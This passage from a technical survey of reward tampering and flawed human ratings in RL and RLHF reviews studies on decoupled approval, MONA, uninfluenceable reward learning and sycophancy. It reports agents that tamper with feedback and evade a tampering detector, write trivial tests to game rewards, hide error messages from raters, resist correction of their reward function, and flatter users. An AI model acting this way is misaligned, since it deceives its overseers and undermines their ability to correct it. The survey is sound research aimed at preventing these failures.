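Decoupled feedback addresses the cause of the problem by letting the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether showering is useful.

Everitt and colleagues assume that a corrupt state can distort everything the agent hears there, while a sound state gives correct information about every state it reports on. The agent can then learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from either

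- a state that the designers know to be safe, or
- more than 2q different states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states.

When many states report on the shower, the agent takes a majority vote. If at most three states are corrupt and seven report, at least four reports are correct and agree.

Sometimes fewer reports are enough. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and both report that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Any other pair of true rewards would mean that both states were corrupt, so the reports must be right. An ordinary agent would see only the 0 in the first state and only the 1 in the second, so it couldn't rule out that both states are worth 0 or that both are worth 1.

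The careful evaluations in Christiano's semi-supervised scheme can meet the first condition if people carry them out where the agent can't interfere, such as in the laboratory. A reward button doesn't meet this condition if the agent can influence when the user presses it. Inferring rewards from a supervisor's actions is also less reliable, because those actions mostly reveal preferences among nearby states.

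These results assume that the corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what people are judging. If people everywhere overrate the same persuasive answer, all seven reports will contain the same mistake, and so will the majority vote. Everitt and colleagues note that handling a supervisor's systematic misjudgements probably requires different assumptions.

### Rating one action while taking another

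*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupled feedback into a practical training method. As in TAMER, a rater scores their approval of each action, taking into account the action's long-term consequences. The algorithm therefore tries to increase only the approval of the current action and ignores later feedback.

At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, and the rater judges the other. Training then changes only the probability of the judged action.

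Suppose that the rater gives honest work 1 and tampering 0, but that carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. In ordinary training, the agent gets a rating for the action it took, so tampering scores 10 and work scores 1. With independent draws, there are four possible cases:

| Action taken | Action judged | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tampering | 0 |
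| Tampering | Work | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

If the policy tampers half the time, all four cases are equally likely. Work receives an average rating of 6 and tampering an average of 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so work is still rated 1 higher.

For a policy with parameters θ, the update is

θ ← θ + α · ( δ(k) + c ) · ∇log π(k)

Here k is the judged action, δ(k) is the rater's approval of it, c is the amount added by tampering, and α is the step size. Because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k, the average contribution of the tampering is

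average of c × average of ∇log π(k)

The second average is always zero. It equals the sum of π(k) · ∇log π(k) over all actions k, which is the gradient of their total probability, and that total is always 1. So the average update is the same as with honest ratings, however large c is.

In the example, the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing work. With honest ratings, the average update is 0.25α, which makes work more likely. Decoupling gives the same average update, but ordinary training gives −2.25α, which makes tampering more likely.

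However, individual updates are much noisier with decoupling. Their standard deviation is about 3.7α, compared with 0.25α with honest ratings. Averaging about 220 updates at the same policy would reduce the standard error to 0.25α. The noise decreases as the policy learns to tamper less.

Having a person judge each proposed action before the agent carries it out gives the same protection. The feedback about that action is uncorrupted, but the agent has to wait for the person at every step. Decoupled approval lets the rater work at a different time.

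### Testing decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes each number, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and can stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

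The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the intended feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
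| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidental contact. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often.

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18%. The approval agent still tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it didn't go looking for them, because the algorithm ignored future feedback. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering but hardly changed the return.

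The detector had caught every episode in which an earlier agent tampered. An agent trained against the detector then learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector's shutdown in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising tampering, and the approver in this experiment didn't try to penalise it.

The results are averages of only two training runs, although tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs for all but the standard agents. A larger limitation is that the approver was simulated by a neural network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, so it could estimate the long-term value of any action. A human rater would have to judge actions that the agent never took and imagine what would have followed. Each agent also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could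 rate.

### Approval without later rewards in language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied the approval part of this approach to language models. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, and it must not depend on what happens after the action. Otherwise, the agent could earn approval for the results of a plan that the overseer never understood. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from later steps, so it can reward an agent for an early action that corrupts a later evaluation.

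In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned a reward for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so almost any code that printed this output would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward but much better code. Both results held on average over ten runs.

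The weak tests in this experiment helped only because a later step used them. MONA removes the training incentive to set up such an advantage, even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick, but it leaves the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, where a model tells users what they already believe, because a single answer is enough to earn an undeserved rating.

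A drawback of the method is that the agent won't learn a good plan if its early steps make no sense to the overseer. AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts at first, so an overseer would probably have given it little approval. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities. In 2025, they didn't recommend training the systems of that time this way, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

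### Planning with the current reward function

An agent may also tamper with the reward function itself, for example by replacing its code or influencing the data that updates it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 2007. Let R(S_t; Θ_t) be the reward that the function in force at time t gives to state S_t. A standard agent at time k maximises

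Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

Under the remedy, it instead judges all future states by the function in force now:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

If a plan includes later rewriting the function to give every state the maximum score, the rewrite doesn't raise the plan's score, because the current function still scores the plan.

This creates a new problem when people want to correct a mistaken reward function. If the agent foresees the correction, it can predict that its later self will pursue something else, which scores badly by the current function. It then has a reason to prevent the correction. The agent lacks this reason only if it also plans as though the current function will stay in force, ignoring how a change would affect its later actions.

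Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks alone, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the mistake, while stepping on two other squares lets the agent change the rewards itself.

- A standard agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects both.
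- An agent that uses the current function and anticipates corrections avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses the current function and ignores future changes neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. It passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

The result for this last agent assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That may be false. For instance, if other people can read the reward function, an agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

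This design also does not protect the information that goes into the reward function. In another version of the grid world, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera, and the current reward function would count them as real. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. An agent that must predict what it will see after the pictures come off has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly, which is difficult if they are the internal state of a neural network.

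RLHF with a fixed reward model has some of the same protection. During a round of training, the policy's answers can't change the reward model's weights, and the algorithm doesn't credit an answer for how it might affect a later reward model. But when developers retrain the reward model on ratings of the policy's new answers, those answers still influence it.

### Reward learning that the agent can't steer

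Another approach lets the agent plan for future corrections but prevents it from choosing what they will be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. The agent can gather evidence about those facts, but it can't change which reward function is correct.

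They also define a weaker property. A process is **unriggable** if the agent's behaviour can't change the reward function it expects to learn on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still let the agent make its reward easier to get. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse the rule, so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. White and Black remain equally likely to be the side whose victory earns the reward, so the average doesn't change, but the agent now gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

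The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker earns 10 points under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward function. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a grid world in which each move costs 0.1 points and the father is closer than the mother. The agent knows how likely each answer is. If it asks neither parent, it gives the two reward functions equal weight. The researchers compared a standard agent with a counterfactual agent, which pursues whatever goal the mother would give it if asked. They treated her answer as correct.

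| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Return it expects | Return by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is random and independent | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

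In the first case, the standard agent wastes moves asking a question whose answer it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would lower its expected reward. The third process is unriggable, but the agent still chooses the more convenient parent, who is wrong half the time.

The counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes down an hour from now could write the function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent can't change its goal by writing a different function.

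This is hard to put into practice. The agent has to predict what people would have said in a situation that never happened, and it may ignore a real correction that they wouldn't have made in that situation. Everitt and colleagues also describe a more direct design, in which the agent treats people's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function. Its designers must specify how feedback relates to the true reward, because the agent never observes the true reward and can't learn the relationship from data. If the specification is wrong, the agent can misread the feedback. The agent may also seek information in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user.

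Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Their warning applies to iterated RLHF. For a language model, the nearest uninfluenceable alternative would be a reward model trained only on answers the policy did not help produce. But this model could fail on new behaviour, as the one in the Pong experiment did.

### When an answer raises its own rating

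Decoupled approval works if tampering adds the same amount on average to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real situations. If tampering instead fixes every rating at 10, honest work's lead in the earlier example shrinks from 1 point to 0.5. The lead disappears if the policy always tampers, because the ratings then contain no information about which action is better.

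The method can fail completely if an action raises its own rating more than the ratings of other actions. Suppose tampering still adds 10 to every rating, plus a further b when the judged action is also tampering. If the policy tampers half the time, tampering receives an average rating of 5 + b/2, which exceeds work's when b is greater than 2. If it tampers only 5% of the time, b must be greater than 20. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that decoupling can still protect a policy that rarely chooses such actions.

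Even this protection doesn't apply to persuasive text. A rater has to read an answer to judge it, so the answer can influence its own rating whether or not the system sends it to a user. In the earlier example with three answers, raters would give the wrong but persuasive answer 0.8 and the correct one 0.6 even if the judged answers were drawn independently. Only the persuasive answer gets the undeserved 0.8 points, so they don't cancel out, and training moves the policy towards that answer.

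For language models, decoupling is therefore more useful against side effects than against persuasion. If an agent can run commands, a rater could judge one proposed command while the agent carries out another. A command that edits the scoring program might then raise every rating equally, and the effect would cancel out. But a misleading description of what a command does would still raise that command's rating.

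A policy can also influence a reward model without misleading anyone. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model to link quality with an irrelevant feature. The model learned to respond to prompts containing the phrase "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a worse answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of Qwen's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the best and worst answers to each prompt as a training pair.

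In 41% of these pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", compared with 0.12% in which only the rejected answer did. A survey of human raters found a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. The raters correctly preferred the better answers, but their choices didn't show whether the keyword was part of the reason.

The reward model learned to favour answers containing the keyword "AI", giving them the higher score in 77% of pairs with similar content. In a separate test on similar pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the answer without the keyword 79% of the time. The reward model's higher scores for the keyword were therefore a prediction error, caused by the policy's own pattern of answers. PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. In further experiments, best-of-n sampling also amplified nine other biases, including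 brand promotion, sexism and statements favouring the model's self-preservation.

Correcting the reward model might not solve the problem. The keyword also became more common when Hahm and colleagues used best-of-n with outside reward models that had no preference for it, because the policy's better answers usually contained it. Drawing the judged answer independently would not help either, since it would come from the same policy. The bias stopped growing when the researchers made the answers with and without the keyword similar in quality.

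Their experiment shows that this kind of influence is possible, but not that it arises in ordinary training, because they deliberately linked quality to bias. If such a link did arise, it would be hard to remove. Hahm and colleagues found that repeated rounds of RLHF and reward models designed to resist such errors couldn't fully solve the problem without making the answers worse.

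## How human ratings fail as ground truth

Ratings can be wrong even when nothing interferes with them. Raters may not see the part of the behaviour that matters, may not have time to check what they do see, or may prefer an answer because it agrees with their views. They also disagree with one another, which makes it unclear what a single reward should represent.

### When raters can't see what matters

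In 2017, OpenAI used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) mentions this case briefly and models the general problem mathematically.

In their model, the policy sees the full state of the world, but the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. Let G(s) be the true total reward of a sequence of events s, and O(s) what the rater sees of it. Different sequences can look the same, so the rater forms a belief B about what happened and judges by the average true reward under that belief:

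G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all sequences s′

Apart from this, the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the same events always look the same to the rater, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant. So G_obs is the rater reward, G is the true reward, and the difference between them is rating error.

Lang and colleagues call the difference overestimation when the events look better than they are and underestimation when they look worse. They then define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy:

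- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy looks better to the rater and has a higher average overestimation.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy has a lower average underestimation but also a lower true reward. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, at least one of these failures occurs. The reason is short. For any policy,

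apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation

The trained policy has a higher apparent reward than the best policy but a lower true reward. Human raters must therefore overestimate its reward more than the best policy's, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

In the main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The agent can also suppress error messages, and the rater reads only the log. The reward is 11 for installing both, 1 for installing the drivers and stopping, −4 for a failed CUDA installation with a visible error message, and −5 for a hidden failure.

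If the log reports the drivers and says nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. Suppose the rater considers these equally likely and so values the silent log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three main policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True reward | Reward as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
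| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors as long as a silent log looks better to the rater than an error message. This incentive would disappear only if the rater believed that more than five in six silent logs concealed a failure.

Suspicious raters can instead lead the policy to attempt a task it should skip. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values such a log at −4.4. The policy then attempts the installation with errors showing, which earns −2.5 instead of 1, because stopping would look like hiding a failure. When the chance of success is below one third, no level of suspicion makes ordinary RLHF choose the best policy, because trusting raters reward hiding errors and suspicious raters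 reward the pointless attempt.

The rater errs because they don't know how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew the exact policy would judge it correctly on average. In the first case, once the policy hides every failure, there is a failure behind every silent log, but the rater still estimates the chance of one at 50%.

One possible remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of the rater's beliefs, so that it can infer the true reward from the rater's choices. With simulated raters, this produced the best policy in three of four test cases, while ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the choices lack some of the information needed to identify the true reward. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the choices determine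 only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors can therefore fit the choices perfectly.

The remedy also requires knowing the raters' beliefs, which vary from person to person. The theorem and the examples show how hidden information distorts training, but not how often this happens in real systems.

### When raters can't check what they see

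A rater can have all the relevant information but lack the time to use it. Wen and colleagues tested this with the reading and programming tasks described earlier. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the policy before or after training.

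None of the three training runs used these evaluators' own verdicts as the reward:

- **Reading, general reward:** a reward model trained on 38,716 public votes from Chatbot Arena, which covered all kinds of requests.
- **Reading, task-specific reward:** a reward model trained on judgements of arguments about such passages, from an earlier study whose raters had no time limit.
- **Programming:** the hand-built rule described earlier, which gave 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests.

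Evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task. In the table, a false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepted, counted only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
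| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the runs. The evaluators tried at least as hard after training: students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. The trained policy's wrong programs were also more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so students had to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

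The choice of training reward determines how much of the undeserved reward is rating error. For example, the rule gives a reward of 1 to a wrong program that passes the two simplest tests, although its true reward is 0. After training, evaluators accepted 48% of wrong programs overall. If they accept programs like this one at the same rate, 0.48 of the undeserved point is rating error. The remaining 0.52 is prediction error, because evaluators would reject such programs 52% of the time.

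In the reading runs, the reward models' errors are harder to separate from the evaluators' errors, because the people who supplied the training data worked under different conditions from the people who judged the results. Even so, the evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose, which would not have happened if the policies had exploited only quirks of the reward models, so the policies must have exploited weaknesses that the reward models and the evaluators shared.

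Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, this reward didn't favor convincing arguments, and evaluators who read the policy's unconvincing ones often answered that they were unsure. The raters therefore missed a real improvement, having earlier credited one that didn't exist. The false-positive rate rose much less than in the main runs, which suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the policies to persuade.

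### A dispute over the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how much these results reveal about ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that the reading task was almost impossible for the policy to learn, because the program cut each passage to 482 tokens during training. In their check, GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened passages.

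The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. In a rerun of the original set-up, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward run, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the whole passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the new model but cut the passage again, accuracy remained close to chance. The missing text was therefore the main obstacle to learning the right answers.

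The cuts don't fully explain the original decline in accuracy. With the new model and the old cuts, accuracy no longer fell as the predicted reward rose, so the decline also depended on the older model or how it was prompted. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three runs and recruited no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether their more accurate policy would also have been more misleading when it was wrong. In the programming task, they found that the training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that students struggled to read.

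Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check long documents either. That is true of many rating jobs, but the original paper didn't mention the restriction and presented the set-up as standard practice.

The human measurements are still valid after the criticism, but they support a narrower conclusion. If a policy can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training makes it better at defending wrong answers, and people with three minutes and the full passage believe it more often. This is another case of hidden information, but here the reward model lacked even more of the information than the raters did.

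### When raters like agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta assistants they tested. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user said they liked it. When a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the error in their analysis, although they could identify the real poet when asked. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

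To find out whether ratings encourage this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ αᵢ φᵢ )

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

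No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify an effect of that size. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score difference of 0.24. If a reward model learns this difference exactly and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^2.4, or about 11. If the reference policy gave that answer half the time, the best policy gives it 92% of the time.

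This calculation assumes that the two answers are otherwise equal. When the user is wrong, the agreeable answer is usually less truthful, so the outcome depends on whether agreement or truthfulness has the greater weight. This may be why some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2.

Adding text in which the user explicitly asked for the truth produced a less sycophantic version of the same reward model. Best-of-n sampling with this version selected more truthful answers, so the network could evidently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores reflected. In a separate comparison, people and reward models both tended to prefer the truth, but they sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

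Raters who prefer an answer that agrees with the user aren't making an error if the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user's claim was valid before counting agreement as a fault. They used a language model to label the claims and to score each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 test items.

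They applied this method to three sets of human preferences. For Anthropic's data, crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena's users judged answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment's annotators came from five countries. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

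| Pairs | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs: preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| All pairs: preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement is much weaker when the user makes an invalid moral claim than a valid factual one, while in Chatbot Arena it is stronger. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to cut off a friend, and then votes on the replies, has a personal interest in the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from how each project recruited and instructed its raters. The projects also collected different questions and answers, so the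 comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters.

These figures suggest that ratings can lead to sycophancy in two ways, which need different remedies. If raters reward agreement with invalid claims, as they seem to in Chatbot Arena, the problem is rating error, and more votes of the same kind will only reinforce it. But a reward model can also learn sycophancy from raters who judge well. If most users in the data are right, agreement usually deserves a high reward, and the model may learn to reward agreement in general. It then overrates agreement with a mistaken user, which the raters would have marked down. This is prediction error, and adding more comparisons in which the user is wrong should reduce it.

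Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. This effect is modest, given that the values were selected to produce it, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

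Some sycophancy doesn't come from the training reward. Across 14 fully trained models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

### When the raters are the users

Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations, follow instructions and answer to a supervisor. Users who press a thumbs-up button judge their own conversations by whatever standard they like, and most users never press it. Chandna and colleagues consider this difference important. They doubt that much can be learned from the reading experiment about training on paid raters' judgements, but they accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

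The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An extra reward can override the main one without anyone removing it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward model scores an honest correction at 0.7 and a flattering answer at 0.5, while the user-feedback model scores them at 0.3 and 0.8. If the developers add the second score with weight w, the correction's total is 0.7 + 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.8w. When w exceeds 0.4, the flattering answer has the higher total, even though the main reward model still scores the correction higher.

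A policy trained on user feedback can also learn to flatter only the users who reward flattery, because their messages reveal something about who is writing. It lacks this opportunity with a fixed group of raters. If these users are a small minority, average satisfaction rises a little and developers will find nothing wrong in most spot checks. To detect the problem, they would need to examine the answers to those users separately.

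### When raters disagree

Some of the disagreements between InstructGPT's contractors were presumably differences of opinion rather than mistakes. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumption of a single reward to control theory, where engineers can state a goal exactly, such as minimizing energy use. Preferences differ between people and change over time. Some economists also argue that people have preferences about their own and each other's preferences, which a score for each answer can't express.

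Two small examples show what a single reward represents when raters conflict. In the first, 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 40% prefer B by 6 points. The first group chooses A 88% of the time, and the second almost never does. Overall, A wins

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 53%

of comparisons, so the reward model scores A 0.12 points above B. But averaging the raters' own scores would put B ahead by 1.2 points. The reward model largely counts votes, because someone who is already certain can't make a choice any more emphatic. Which answer should win is a further question. A 6-point gap means that a person chooses very consistently, and this may or may not mean that they care more.

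Training then hides the disagreement among raters. With β at 0.02 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, a reward gap of 0.12 makes the best policy choose A more than 99% of the time, even though 53% of raters preferred it.

In the second example, the result depends on which other answers the raters happened to see. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, with no slips. If the developers collect comparisons of A and B only, A scores higher. If they collect all three pairs equally often, B does:

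| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

When every pair appears equally often, fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average share of wins. Here the best fit puts B about 0.3 points above A and so predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do. More ratings wouldn't change this, because the error comes from combining two different rankings into one. Adding answer C to the data reversed the model's order of A and B without changing anyone's opinion of either.

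A single fitted reward combines raters' preferences in a way that depends on the choice of raters, the answers they compare and the loss function. It needn't match the preferences of any one rater. The true reward becomes uncertain too, because even fully informed people may disagree. When they do, researchers have to decide whose standard counts before they can tell whether a preference for answer A over answer B is a rating error.

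Lambert and colleagues argue that the organisation that builds the application is responsible for deciding whose preferences to include and how to weight them, and should be able to state what it chose. Better sampling makes the group of raters more representative, but the organisation must still choose how to combine their preferences.

### Where training on ratings works

Training on fallible ratings can still improve real quality, as long as better answers earn higher ratings on average. Suppose raters accept 70% of correct answers and 47% of wrong ones. They make many mistakes, but they still approve correct answers more often, so training on their ratings favours correct answers.

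Much of the evidence in this section fits that description. Sharma and colleagues found that raters rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement. Before training, the students in Wen and colleagues' study judged 69% of programs correctly. The corrected reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues raised accuracy by 23 points with a reward model built from public votes, even though most of those votes were on unrelated chatbot conversations.

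The weakness of this defence is that the raters' accuracy depends on what the policy writes. In the general-reward reading run, evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%. If they also accept 70% of correct answers, their verdicts no longer favour correct answers over wrong ones, and there is no reason to expect further training on those verdicts to make the policy more accurate.

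Whether training reaches that point depends partly on whether it is easier for the policy to learn to find the right answer or to defend a wrong one. In the reading task, this depended largely on how much of the passage the policy could see.

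## Better-informed ratings and rewards checked against facts

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the mistakes that raters share, so developers have to change how answers are labeled to reduce them. They can ask people to judge an answer after learning its consequences, help raters find the answer's faults, or replace the rating with an automated test. These methods can all bring the label closer to the true reward, but they also introduce new errors.

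### Rating after the outcome

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. If a shopping chatbot wrongly claims that a television has 8K resolution, a customer who wanted 8K will be pleased until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed delaying the rating until that point. Exposing real people to bad outcomes would be costly and unethical, so they simulated the consequences:

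1. The chatbot sees the prices and features of three products. The user sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest.
2. The user buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the buyer finding out whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The rater compares two such episodes, knowing how each one ended.

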